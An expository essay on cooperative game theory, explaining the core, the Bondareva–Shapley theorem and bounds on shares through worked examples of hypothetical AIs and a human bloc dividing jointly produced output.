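# Empty cores and whether humans can belong to a stable coalition of advanced AIs

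## What does it mean for a coalition to be stable?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can gain by working together and how they might divide the gains. Economists have used it to study trading partnerships, markets for young doctors and parliaments, and it also applies to an economy with very capable AIs. Suppose a few advanced AI systems do most of the productive work, humans do some of it, and together they produce more than they could apart. They then have to divide what they produce. An AI with too small a share can leave, alone or with others, and so can the humans. A division is stable if no group could do better for all its members by leaving. The set of all stable divisions is called the core, and whether humans can belong to a stable coalition of advanced AIs depends heavily on what it contains.

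### The terms, on a small firm

*Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a firm with one senior partner, Mary, and two juniors, Peter and Paul. Any group of these three players is a coalition, including each person alone and all three together. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure on their own by acting together. Mary alone can earn 50 and each junior alone 10. The two juniors together can earn 25, Mary and either junior 90, and the whole firm 135. The function v, which gives the worth of every coalition, is called the characteristic function.

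Payoff is transferable if the members of a coalition can split its worth in any way they like, as they can with money. Peter and Paul, for example, could divide their 25 as 15 and 10, or as 24 and 1. An allocation, x, divides the worth of the whole group among its members, for instance 60 to Mary, 40 to Peter and 35 to Paul. We write x(S) for the total that the members of a coalition S receive, so if S is Peter and Paul, x(S) is 40 + 35 = 75.

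Now try giving Mary 115 and each junior 10. The juniors receive 20 between them and could earn 25 without her, so they can leave and pay themselves 12.50 each. They block the allocation. In general S can block x whenever v(S) is greater than x(S), because S then has enough to make every one of its members better off. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition can block:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

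where N stands for everyone. In Mary's firm the core is large. Her share can be anything from 50, which she could earn alone, up to 110, which leaves the juniors exactly their 25.

The size of the core depends on how much smaller groups can get by themselves. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, showed this with three players who can make 3 units together and nothing alone. If a pair can't make anything either, every division of the 3 units is in the core. If a pair can make 1 unit, the core contains every division that gives nobody more than 2. If a pair can make 2, the core contains only the division that gives each player 1, and if a pair can make 3, no division is stable.

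Francis Edgeworth described the core in 1881, before it had that name, as the "final settlements" of traders who could always withdraw and deal among themselves. Game theorists usually credit the modern definition to Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley in the 1950s. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that the first definition is in Shapley's 1955 paper and not in Gillies's work.

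### Two AIs and a human bloc

The players in this example are AI 1, AI 2 and the human bloc, H, which is all humans treated as a single player. A stands for the two AIs together. The worths below are invented and measured in something the players value and can give each other, such as money or computing power.

| Coalition | Worth | What a stable allocation must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 20 | AI 1's share ≥ 20 |
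| AI 2 | 10 | AI 2's share ≥ 10 |
| H | 10 | H's share ≥ 10 |
| A (AI 1 and AI 2) | 85 | AI 1's share + AI 2's share ≥ 85 |
| AI 1 and H | 55 | AI 1's share + H's share ≥ 55 |
| AI 2 and H | 45 | AI 2's share + H's share ≥ 45 |
| N (everyone) | 100 | the three shares add up to exactly 100 |

Humans add 35 to what either AI can make alone, but only 15 to what the two AIs can make together, raising it from 85 to 100. Perhaps each AI is good at some of the work that the other would otherwise have to leave to humans.

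In the core, the two AIs together must get at least 85 of the 100, so humans can get at most 15. AI 1 and the humans together must get at least 55, which leaves at most 45 for AI 2. AI 2 and the humans must get at least 45, which leaves at most 55 for AI 1. The humans must also get at least the 10 they can make alone. The AIs' minimum shares of 20 and 10 don't restrict the core further, since the other conditions already give each AI more than that. So the core consists of every division of 100 in which humans get between 10 and 15, AI 1 gets at most 55 and AI 2 gets at most 45. One such division is 48 to AI 1, 40 to AI 2 and 12 to the humans.

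Another division gives the humans more, with 40 going to AI 1, 35 to AI 2 and 25 to the humans. The AIs would get 75 together, but they can make 85 on their own. They block the division and leave with 45 and 40, which makes each of them 5 units better off. The humans are left with the 10 they can make alone.

Humans can also be on the side that leaves. Suppose AI 1 demands 60, leaving 28 for AI 2 and 12 for the humans. AI 2 and the humans would get 40 between them, but they can make 45 without AI 1, so they can both do better by leaving and taking, say, 31 and 14. As long as humans are a useful partner to one AI, they limit what the other can take.

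Treating humanity as one player keeps the number of possible coalitions at seven, but it rules out a plausible case in which AI 1 and half of the world's people form a coalition against AI 2 and the other half. It also favors humans in one respect, because it assumes that they never undercut one another.

### What the definition takes for granted

When the two AIs reject the division of 40, 35 and 25 and leave as a pair, each relies on the other's promise to take only its agreed share of the 85. Cooperative game theory assumes that the members of a coalition can make such agreements binding. If they cannot, the pair cannot count on the full 85, and the humans' position is better than it appears from the table.

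A blocking coalition might itself fall apart, because some of its members could do still better by leaving it. Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, showed that the core stays the same even if only credible coalitions can block. A coalition is credible if it has at least one internal division that no smaller credible coalition inside it would block. Suppose a coalition S can improve on an allocation x for all its members but is not credible. Then a smaller credible coalition inside S can block any division S chooses, including the one that improves on x. Call the coalition that blocks that division T. Its members do better than they would under S's division, and therefore better than under x, so T can block x itself. Any allocation that some coalition can block can therefore be blocked by a credible one.

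Ray's test only looks at groups inside S. The players left outside might try to win a member back with a better offer, and the definition of the core doesn't account for this. In the example, the humans can't make AI 1 a better offer without losing by it. AI 1 has 45 after the walkout, and AI 1 and the humans can make 55 together, so just matching AI 1's 45 would leave the humans with the 10 they already have.

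The players must also know what each coalition is worth. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, point out that when they don't, the right definition of the core depends on how much information the members of a coalition can share. That could matter a lot between humans and AIs, because humans may find it hard to check whether the AIs could really make 85 without them, and the 85 is the most important number in the table.

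Transferable payoff is an easier assumption to accept for money than for most other things. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives two cases where it fails: hospitals that fix young doctors' wages before the matching begins, and organ donation, where people find side-payments repugnant. In the version of the theory for such cases, there is no single sum to divide, and a coalition blocks an outcome if it can bring about another that all its members prefer.

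Finally, as Serrano (2007) notes in *Cooperative Games*, the standard set-up assumes that a coalition can secure its worth whatever outsiders do. In our example, the AIs can leave the humans out, but they cannot reduce the 10 that the humans can make on their own. This is a strong assumption to make about advanced AIs.

### Bargaining and fairness

The definition of the core does not include how players reach a core allocation, but Serrano describes several bargaining procedures that lead to one. In a procedure by Perry and Reny (1994), any player may at any moment propose a coalition that includes them and a way to split its payoff. If every member accepts, that coalition leaves with its payoff and the others carry on; if anyone refuses, any player may make a new proposal. If the game and all the smaller games within it have stable divisions, and players do not base their behaviour on what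 happened earlier, the outcomes of this procedure are exactly the core allocations. A proposal outside the core cannot last, because some member of a blocking coalition always has a reason to propose something else.

Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, observes that a blocking coalition leaves without regard for the players left behind, who may then have good reason to prevent it from forming. He concludes that a procedure yields exactly the core allocations only if it restricts what the players left behind can do or ensures that the departure does not hurt them. In the example, humans lose 15 when the AIs leave the division that gave them 25, so humans would obstruct the departure if they could.

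The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites laboratory experiments from 1976 in which subjects had to reach agreement without formal rules for making and accepting proposals. The results supported the prediction that the subjects would end up in the core. Because the subjects were people, the experiments are weak evidence about AIs.

A fair division is not necessarily stable. The best-known answer to what each player deserves is the Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each player the average of what they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the game above, the humans arrive first in two of the six orders and add 10, second in two and add 35, and last in two and add 15, for an average of 20. The same calculation gives 45 to AI 1 and 35 to AI 2. The AIs then hold 80 together but can make 85 alone, so they block this division. The textbook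 chapter *The Core* has a similar case, in which three adventurers divide 1,000 gold coins. The Shapley value gives them 350, 450 and 200, and the first two leave because they can secure 900 without the third.

The Shapley value and the core do not always conflict. Mary's Shapley value is 80, the midpoint of her stable range. Shapley proved in 1971 that his value lies in the core whenever players add at least as much to larger coalitions as to smaller ones. Mary's firm meets that condition, but the AI game does not, because the humans' contribution drops from 35 to 15 when the second AI joins. Like the core, the Shapley value gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition, so appealing to this kind of fairness would not secure a share for humans who add nothing.

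### Membership, a share, and enough to live on

Saying that humans have a place in a stable coalition might mean that they belong to the coalition that forms, that they receive a positive share, or that they receive enough to live on. Humans can easily belong to the coalition but receive nothing, or receive a positive share that is too small to live on.

A member of a coalition can receive nothing from it, as in Serrano's example of a parliament. One party has 90 of the 100 seats, five small parties have 2 each, and a simple majority decides. The only core allocation gives the large party everything. The small parties may well join the governing coalition and vote with it, but their share is still zero because the large party can pass anything without them. Humans can also have a share without belonging to a coalition that includes an AI. If the two AIs in the example leave, the humans still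 have the 10 that they make for themselves.

A stable allocation can give humans a positive share that is too small to live on. Suppose humanity needs 12 units to keep everyone alive. Giving 50 to AI 1, 40 to AI 2 and 10 to the humans satisfies every condition in the table, so the allocation is stable, but some people die. The humans cannot block it because they can make no more than 10 on their own and neither AI gains by leaving with them.

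Economists have studied this possibility for ordinary markets. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, observe that the standard theory of competitive markets assumes everyone can survive without trade, and since trade cannot make them worse off, nobody starves. They drop that assumption and model an economy of many small farmers who own different amounts of land. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of food takes one unit of land and one of labour to grow, that each person needs one unit of food to live and can supply two units of labour, and that there are 1.2 units of land per person. The land can yield 1.2 units of food per person, which is enough for everyone. But 60% of the farmers, working full time, can cultivate all the land, and if ownership is unequal enough, the other 40% starve.

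Many of those who starve own some land. If the smallest holding on which a farmer can survive is half a unit, each unit of land rents for two-thirds of a unit of food. A farmer with 0.3 units of land then gets 0.2 units of food and dies. Dividing the land equally would have kept everyone alive. Yet if holdings are spread smoothly enough for the market to settle, the outcome is in the core. It is also efficient in the economist's sense that no change could make some people better off without making others worse off. As Coles and Hammond put it, non-survivors cannot necessarily block an allocation to bring about their own survival. They would need enough resources of their own, or partners who gain by joining them.

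## When is no division of the gains stable?

The core contained many divisions in the game with two AIs and a human bloc, but in some games it contains none. Suppose that AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3 each make nothing alone, any two of them can make 80, and all three can make 100. They make the most when all three work together, but no division of the 100 is stable.

If the three AIs divide the 100 equally, each gets 33⅓. AI 1 and AI 2 then have 66⅔ between them but could make 80 without AI 3, so they block the division and take 40 each. If they offer AI 3 the other 20 to stay, the division becomes 40, 40 and 20. AI 1 and AI 3 now have 60 between them, so they can leave and take 50 and 30. Every other division fails too, because the two AIs with the smallest shares always have at most 66⅔ between them and can make 80 without the third.

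Leaving doesn't settle the matter, because the excluded AI can make one member of the pair a better offer:

| What happens | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 and AI 2 leave together | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| AI 3 wins over AI 1 | 45 | 0 | 35 |
| AI 2 wins over AI 3 | 0 | 35 | 45 |
| AI 1 wins over AI 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Both members of each new pair gain by the move, and after three moves the players are back where they started. No other division between two AIs is stable either, because whenever two AIs divide 80, one of them gets 40 or less, and the excluded AI can offer that one 50 and keep 30.

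### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

A game has infinitely many possible divisions, so checking them one at a time is impossible. In 1963, Olga Bondareva published a general test for whether any of them is stable, which uses only the worths of the coalitions. Shapley (1967) found it independently in *On balanced sets and cores*.

Suppose each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. A coalition that operates half the time uses half of each member's time and produces half its worth. A timetable gives every coalition S a weight w(S), the fraction of the time that S operates. The weights cannot be negative, and for each player, the weights of the coalitions that include that player must add to 1. Game theorists call such numbers balancing weights.

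The three AIs could give each pair a weight of one half, so that each AI spends half its time with each of the other two. This timetable would yield ½ × 80 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 80 = 120.

By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty exactly when no timetable yields more than the whole group can make:

the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions S ≤ v(N), for every set of balancing weights.

A game that meets this condition is balanced. The three AIs fail it, because 120 is more than 100.

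If every weight in a timetable is 0 or 1, the players split into separate groups. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, therefore describe balanced sets of coalitions as "generalized partitions". Fractional timetables matter because a game can pass every test that uses only separate groups and still have an empty core. The three AIs pass all of those tests, since a pair and a single AI make only 80 between them, but this does not guarantee that a stable division of their gains exists.

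The weights need not be equal. Shapley and Shubik give a timetable for four players in which player 1 spends a third of the time with each of the others, and those three spend their remaining two-thirds together. Suppose the players are four AIs. AI 1 can make 60 with any one of the others, the other three can make 75 without it, and all four can make 100. The timetable yields 20 + 20 + 20 + 50 = 110, which is more than 100, so the core is empty. We can also check this directly, since the trio must get at least 75, which leaves AI 1 with at most 25. Each of the others must then get at least 35 for its pair with AI 1 to reach 60, and the three of them would need 105.

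### Why the test works

Suppose a sponsor wants to pay the players enough that no coalition would gain by leaving, and wants to spend as little as possible. The sponsor has to solve this problem:

minimize x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

This is a linear programme, meaning that the total and the conditions use only sums of the unknown payments. The smallest possible total is at least v(N), because the whole group is one of the coalitions. If it equals v(N), the players can cover it with what they make together, and the payments are a core allocation. If it is more than v(N), the core is empty.

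For the three AIs, the conditions that matter are

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 80,
x₁ + x₃ ≥ 80,
x₂ + x₃ ≥ 80.

Each AI appears in two of the three conditions, so multiplying each condition by one half and adding them gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 120. Giving each AI 40 meets all three conditions with a total of exactly 120, so 120 is the smallest total that works.

The halves in this calculation are the balancing weights from the timetable, and the same step works in any game. Multiply the condition for each coalition S by w(S) and add up the results. Each player's weights add up to 1, so the left side is just x(N), and we get

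x(N) ≥ the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions S.

The bill is therefore at least as large as the yield of any timetable. This proves one direction of the theorem, that the core is empty if some timetable yields more than v(N).

For the other direction, we need to know that the best timetable yields exactly as much as the smallest bill, with no gap between them. Finding the best timetable is a linear programme too, the dual of the sponsor's:

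maximize the sum of w(S) × v(S), subject to each player's weights adding up to 1 and no weight being negative.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programmes have the same optimal value. So if no timetable yields more than v(N), the smallest bill is v(N) and a stable division exists. *The Core* gives the proof in this form. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva also found the Bondareva–Shapley theorem through duality, while Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones.

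A coalition's weight in the best timetable also measures how much the sponsor's smallest bill rises for each extra unit the coalition could make on its own. AI 1 and AI 2 have a weight of one half, so if they could make 82 together instead of 80, the smallest bill would rise from 120 to 121.

In *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, Cornet and Pintér (2026) derive the theorem using an idea from finance. They show that balancedness corresponds to the absence of arbitrage, which is a riskless profit from trading the same thing at two prices. In our example, running each pair half the time uses the same AI time as running the whole group full time. A trader who could buy that time for 100 as a group and sell it for 120 in pairs would make a riskless profit of 20. Cornet and Pintér also cover games with infinitely many players, where the theorem needs the extra condition that there is some limit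 to how negative a coalition's worth can be. For any finite number of AIs and humans, the theorem holds as stated.

### How much the whole group has to make

If all three AIs together could make 120, the core would contain exactly one division, 40 for each. At 130 it would contain every division that gives nobody more than 50. The original example falls 20 units short of 120, and this shortfall is its cost of stability, the smallest outside payment that would make the core non-empty. *The Core* has a similar case in which the pairs can make 90, 80 and 70. Half of their sum is again 120, and if the whole group makes exactly that, the only stable division is 50, 40 and 30.

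With three players, we usually need to check only the half-time timetable. Shapley and Shubik note that if separate groups never lose by merging, we can ignore timetables in which two of the coalitions have no member in common. Three players then have a stable division exactly when half the sum of the three pairs' worths is no more than v(N).

In the example of the two AIs and the human bloc, the pairs could make 85, 55 and 45. Half their sum is 92.5, which is less than the 100 that all three can make together, so the core is non-empty. If humans become more useful to each AI, so that either AI can make 60 with them, and nothing else changes, half the sum rises to 102.5 and the core is empty. In a stable division, the humans could still get at most 15, because the two AIs can make 85 without them. But each AI could now get at most 40, because the other AI and the humans can make 60. These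 limits add up to 95, which is less than the 100 to be divided. Humans can therefore lose their stable share when they become more useful to every AI, because no division is stable any more.

With more players, the number of timetables to check grows very fast. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (Laplace Mermoud and Popoli, 2024) counts the minimal balanced collections, which are the sets of coalitions that must be checked to apply the theorem. There are 6 for three players, 42 for four, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven. For seven players, solving the sponsor's problem directly is much easier, because there are only 127 coalitions. But the number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new player and passes a billion at thirty. In an economy with many separate AIs, probably nobody could list the worth of every coalition, so nobody could be sure whether a stable division existed.

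### Prizes that only some can take

The simplest game with an empty core is a majority vote among three players, which Serrano uses as his example. Any two players can take a prize worth 1, and a player alone gets nothing. If each of the three pairs formed for half of the time, the pairs would take 1.5 in total, but the three players have only 1 to divide.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) states that in games where every coalition gets either the whole prize or nothing, the core is non-empty exactly when some player has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without that player. If some coalition can win without a given player, its members must receive the whole prize in any stable division, so that player gets nothing. If no player has a veto, every player must get nothing, which is impossible because the whole prize has to be divided. A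 player with a veto can keep the whole prize in a stable division, as the party with 90 of the 100 seats did in Serrano's parliament.

Harris and colleagues want to share out credit for AI-generated content among the people whose work the AI system drew on. If any two of three web pages contain enough to answer a user's question, no page has a veto, so no division of the credit is stable. They write that the core is "rarely nonempty" and settle for divisions that keep the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. They don't measure how often the core is nonempty. In a game with varying amounts to divide, the core can be nonempty without a veto, as in Mary's firm, where nobody has a veto and the core is large.

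If the three AIs could follow the best timetable, working half-time in each pair, they would make 120, so 100 would be the wrong figure for the worth of the whole group. Shapley and Shubik define the cover of a game by making this correction for every coalition, and prove that the core is non-empty exactly when the correction leaves v(N) unchanged. An empty core therefore requires some obstacle to dividing one's time, such as an exclusive contract or a prize that cannot be split. Markets in divisible goods have no such obstacle, and their core is never empty.

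An AI system that runs as many copies might be able to work with several partners at once more easily than a person could. If so, a stable division of what AIs produce through ordinary work may well exist. An empty core seems more likely when coalitions compete for something that only one of them can hold at a time, such as control of a government.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

A game is convex if each player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it, which is Shapley's condition for his value to be stable. The core of a convex game is never empty. *The Core* shows that claims on a bankrupt estate form a convex game if the worth of a group of creditors is whatever would be left for them after all the others had been paid in full.

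In a convex game, if the players arrive one at a time and each is paid what they add, the resulting division is stable. In Mary's firm, Mary arrives first and gets 50, Peter raises the total to 90 and gets 40, and Paul raises it to 135 and gets 45. When a member of a coalition S arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, possibly with others. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much to that whole group as to the earlier members of S alone. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) between them, so S cannot block the division. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the corners of its core, and is therefore stable.

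The game with three AIs isn't convex, because the second AI to join adds 80 and the third adds only 20. If each AI receives what it adds, the first gets 0, the second 80 and the third 20, so the first and third can leave and make 80 together. A game can have a stable division without being convex, though. Our game with two AIs and a human bloc isn't convex either, but its core is non-empty.

Teams of AI agents may not be convex. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, models teams of language-model agents that specialize in skills such as planning, coding and checking. A team's worth is the quality of its result minus the costs of delay, errors, duplicated work and running each agent. Because skills overlap, Eslami assumes that an agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one inside it. A second checker, for instance,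 adds less than the first. This is the opposite of convexity, so convexity's guarantee of a non-empty core does not apply. If no skills overlap, the core is non-empty because each agent can receive what it would make alone. Eslami leaves open whether the core is empty in other cases.

By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is empty if some timetable yields more than the whole team makes. If we add the natural assumption that a team with no members is worth nothing, then with diminishing returns, the timetable in which every agent works alone all the time yields at least as much as the whole team makes. It yields strictly more, and the core is therefore empty, unless no agent's contribution ever shrinks, which is the case Eslami sets aside. For example, if two agents can make 60 each alone and 100 together, any division of the 100 gives at least one of them less than 60.

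This problem is milder than that of the three AIs, which produce the most by staying together, because Eslami's agents should not all be on one team. In a simulation with eight invented agents, activating all of them achieved only 38.8% of the best possible net worth, while a simple selection rule that activated about two agents on average achieved 99.5%. If the agents are free to work separately, it is stable for each to work alone and keep what it makes. This assumes that each agent could find someone to pay for its work, which is doubtful if they all offer to do the same task.

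### Who is left out

An empty core means that for every division of the gains, including those that leave humans out, there is a coalition that can block it. It doesn't imply that the AIs will exclude humans, or that a coalition of AIs needs humans to hold together.

If the human bloc replaces AI 3 in the first example, any two of the three players can make 80 and all three can make 100. If the AIs take 50 each and leave the humans nothing, AI 1 and the humans can block the division by leaving together and taking 60 and 20. If the humans get 40 and the AIs 30 each, the two AIs can block it by leaving together and taking 40 each. Humans have no secure share in this game, and any coalition that excludes them is also unstable.

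If all three AIs stay and humans join as a fourth player who contributes nothing to any coalition, the core is still empty. But some pair of AIs can now block any given division on their own, and no AI gains by bringing the humans in. The core can therefore be empty whether every AI wants the humans as a partner, as in the previous game, or none of them needs the humans.

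## How much must a stable division give humans, and how much can it?

A game with a stable division usually has many, and they can differ a lot in how much they give humans. But we can calculate limits on the human share that hold for all of them from three numbers: what humans can make alone, what the AIs can make without humans, and what everyone can make together.

### The floor and the ceiling

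The human bloc H is a coalition in its own right, so a stable division must give it at least what it can make alone:

x(H) ≥ v(H).

This is the floor. All the AIs together, A, are a coalition too, so a stable division must also satisfy x(A) ≥ v(A). Humans receive whatever the AIs do not, which is v(N) − x(A). Since x(A) is at least v(A), humans can receive at most v(N) − v(A). This is the ceiling, and it equals what the whole group would lose without humans. Every core allocation therefore satisfies

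v(H) ≤ x(H) ≤ v(N) − v(A).

Suppose a division gives humans d more than the ceiling. The AIs then receive v(A) − d in total. If they leave together, they can make v(A) and share the extra d, so every one of them gains. In the first example with two AIs, the ceiling was 15. The division that gave humans 25 exceeded it by 10, so each AI gained 5 by leaving.

A null player adds nothing to any coalition. Such a player makes nothing alone, so the floor on their share is zero. The other players can make all of v(N) without them, so the ceiling is also zero, and any core allocation gives a null player nothing.

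A player can have a ceiling of zero without being a null player, because the ceiling depends only on what the player adds to the group of all the others. Humans might be very useful to each AI by itself, but if the AIs together can produce just as much without humans, no stable division gives humans anything.

If the AIs act as a single player, every division that gives humans a share between the floor and the ceiling is stable. Modica, in *Game Theory LM-77*, treats this two-partner case as the fundamental example and remarks that the core does not indicate where in that range the partners will settle.

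The floor and the ceiling correspond to different kinds of power. Rosenmüller and Sudhölter (2002), in *Formation of Cartels in Glove Markets and the Modiclus*, call v(N) − v(A) the "preventive power" of the players outside A, meaning what they can stop the others from achieving. They point out that a trade union usually threatens a strike rather than claiming that its members could produce much without the employer. Similarly, humans who could make very little alone might still have a high ceiling if the AIs could not manage without them. Its height in practice would depend on how much work remained that only humans could do, or that humans could do more cheaply than AIs.

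### A game in which humans get between 1 and 4

Suppose there are three identical AIs and a human bloc, and that AIs become more productive as more of them work together. Humans add a little to every group:

| AIs in the coalition | Worth without humans | Worth with humans | What humans add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Two | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Three | 90 | 94 | 4 |

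The whole group makes 94. A stable division must give the humans at least 1 and can give them at most 94 − 90 = 4. Both ends of this range are stable. If the humans get 4 and each AI gets 30, the three AIs have exactly the 90 they could make alone. If the humans get 1 and each AI gets 31, the humans have exactly what they could make alone. In both cases, every other coalition gets more than it could make by leaving.

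Humans and AIs add more to larger coalitions than to smaller ones, so the game is convex. If players join one at a time and each receives the value they add, the resulting division is stable whatever the order. Humans get the smallest share a stable division allows if they join first and the largest if they join last. The core of a convex game always includes divisions that give them any share in between.

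The Shapley value averages over all the orders. Humans arrive first, second, third and last equally often, so they get (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, and each AI gets 30.5. The nucleolus, another way to choose a single division, gives humans the same amount. As *The Core* explains, it makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next most dissatisfied, and so on. Here the coalitions closest to leaving are the humans, who get x(H) − 1 more than they could make alone, and the three AIs together, who get 4 − x(H) more. These margins are equal when the humans get 2.5.

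So humans would get about 2.7% of the total by either method, and at most 4.3%. If the three AIs could make 9,000 together instead of 90 and humans still added 4, the most humans could get would still be 4, which would be less than 0.05% of the total.

### When AIs compete for humans

The floor is often well below the least that a stable division can give humans. Suppose two AIs and a human bloc can each make nothing alone, any two of them can make 60, and all three can make 90. The humans' floor is zero and their ceiling is 90 − 60 = 30, but the only stable division gives each player 30.

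To see why, consider the two coalitions that contain humans and one AI. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the AIs' shares, we need

x₁ + x(H) ≥ 60,
x₂ + x(H) ≥ 60.

Adding these gives x₁ + x₂ + 2x(H) ≥ 120. The three shares add up to 90, so x(H) must be at least 30, and the ceiling is also 30. If the AIs tried to keep 35 each and leave humans 20, AI 1 and the humans would have 55 together but could make 60 by leaving AI 2 out. AI 2 could make the humans the same offer. Humans get 30 because each AI would rather have them as a partner than lose them to the other.

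This protection becomes weaker if all three players can make more together while the pairs still make 60:

| Worth of the whole group | Least that humans get | Most that humans get |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 110 | 10 | 50 |
| 120 | 0 | 60 |

As the total grows, leaving becomes less attractive for the humans and a single AI, so the threat to leave is weaker. When the total is 120, the two AIs can keep 60 each, which leaves nothing for the humans, and neither AI can gain by leaving with them.

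An AI can even raise the minimum human share without getting anything itself. Modica has an exercise about a resource owner with two possible partners, and we can put humans in the owner's place. Humans make 1 alone, 2 with AI 1, 3 with AI 2 and 3 with both, while the AIs make nothing without humans. In every stable division, AI 1 gets nothing and humans get between 2 and 3. Without AI 1, humans could get anything from 1 to 3. AI 1 raises the minimum to 2 because humans could make that much with it, even though they make more with AI 2.

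For any game with a stable division, we can find the least human share by solving a linear programme:

minimize x(H), subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Maximizing x(H) under the same conditions gives the largest share. These conditions also imply the floor and the ceiling, so both the least and the largest human share lie between them. Competition among AIs can raise the least share from the floor as far as the ceiling, but no further. If the AIs can make 99 of 100 units without humans, no stable division gives humans more than 1, however much the AIs compete.

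If competition requires a larger human share than the ceiling allows, the core is empty. This happened when the human bloc replaced AI 3 in the game where any pair can make 80 and all three players can make 100. The two coalitions that pair the humans with one AI require a human share of at least 80 + 80 − 100 = 60, but the ceiling is 20.

Duality gives another way to find the least human share, using timetables like those in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Each AI gets t units of time and humans get t + 1, and the players divide their time among coalitions in the most productive way. We then subtract t × v(N), which is what the whole group could make in t units of time. The least human share is the largest result over all t ≥ 0. In the game with worths of 60 and 90, the best choice is t = 1. The humans spend one unit of time with each AI, and the pairs make 120 in total, which is 30 more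 than the 90 the whole group would make. If t is zero, only the humans have any time, so they work alone and the result is the floor. In effect, the calculation measures what one extra unit of human time could add if everyone were free to change partners.

The largest share can also be below the ceiling. For example, if the AIs cannot agree on how to divide v(A) among themselves, keeping them in the group takes more than v(A), which leaves less for humans.

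### What changes when humans bargain separately

So far we have treated humans as a single player. Suppose an AI needs one person's help to make 100, and either of two people could do the job equally well. Neither the AI nor the people can make anything without the other. If one person gets 10 and the AI keeps 90, the AI can offer the other person 5 and keep 95. Because either person can be replaced this way, the AI gets all 100 in the only stable division, and both people get zero.

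If there is one person and two interchangeable AIs, and the job needs the person and either AI, the person takes everything. And if there are two people but they bargain as one, the AI can no longer play them off against each other:

| Who bargains | Stable divisions of 100 |
|---|---|
| One AI and two separate people | The AI gets 100 |
| Two separate AIs and one person | The person gets 100 |
| One AI and two people as a bloc | Any split between the AI and the bloc |

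Game theorists call these glove markets, after the standard example, in which some traders have left-hand gloves, others have right-hand gloves, and only pairs have value. Rosenmüller and Sudhölter describe the core for large markets of this kind. A small change in the number of traders on one side can change the core completely. Suppose 1,000 AIs each need one person, and each pair makes 1 unit. If there are 1,001 people, they get nothing, but if there are 999, they get the full unit from each pair. If there are exactly 1,000, any rate of pay from 0 to 1 is stable, as long as every person gets the same rate.

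Rosenmüller and Sudhölter think the core gives too little weight to what the more numerous side could achieve by organizing. They propose the modiclus, a solution that considers both what a coalition can achieve and what it can prevent. In glove markets, it often gives the two sides equal shares, regardless of how many traders each side has. They assume that cartels are legal and that members can enforce their agreement, so the result does not help people who cannot hold a bloc together.

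In most kinds of production, output does not depend entirely on one extra worker. *G&S TA 7*, a set of exercises by Crosetto, considers a landowner whose output rises more slowly with each additional worker. Suppose an AI owns all the land and can make 40 alone, 70 with one person, 90 with two and 100 with three. If the three people compete with one another, none of them can get more than the 10 that the third person adds, so they can get at most 30 in total. If they bargain as one, they can get up to 60, which is the total of 100 minus the 40 the AI can make alone.

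*Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) explains the general reason for this. Forming a bloc rules out every coalition that includes some of its members but not others. This removes some of the conditions that a stable division must satisfy and adds none, so every division that was stable before is still stable, and there may be new ones. If a stable division already existed, forming a human bloc therefore never reduces the most that humans can get from a stable division, and never increases the least.

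The floor and ceiling for humanity as a whole are the same whether or not people organize, because all humans could leave together even if they usually bargained separately, and so could all the AIs. Organizing can help people get closer to the ceiling.

The same reasoning applies when AIs form a bloc. In the game with worths of 60 and 90, a stable division had to give humans 30 when the AIs bargained separately. If the two AIs bargain as one, they can still make 60 without humans, but the humans can no longer leave with just one of them. Any human share from 0 to 30 is then stable, so the most humans can get is still 30, but the least they can get falls from 30 to 0.

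### How complete must a human bloc be?

With many separate players on both sides, there is usually little left to bargain over. Serrano describes Debreu and Scarf's 1963 theorem about economies in which people trade goods. As such an economy grows by adding copies of the same traders, the core shrinks towards the outcomes of competitive markets, in which everyone takes prices as given.

Something similar happens in a model of production in *On the Stability of Collusion* (d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, 1986), which has equal numbers of workers and owners of capital and assumes that doubling both doubles output. We can replace the owners of capital with AIs and suppose that output is the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of AIs, so that 100 people and 100 AIs make 100, and one person and one AI make 1.

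If nobody forms a bloc, any person and any AI must together receive at least 1, or they would leave as a pair. Everyone can be divided into 100 such pairs, and there are only 100 units to share, so each pair gets exactly 1. Without one of the people, everyone else could make √(99 × 100), or about 99.499, so no person can get more than about 0.501. The same limit applies to each AI, which leaves each person at least about 0.499. The people therefore get between about 49.9 and 50.1 in total. With two people and two AIs, the range would be much wider, from about 41% to 59% of output.

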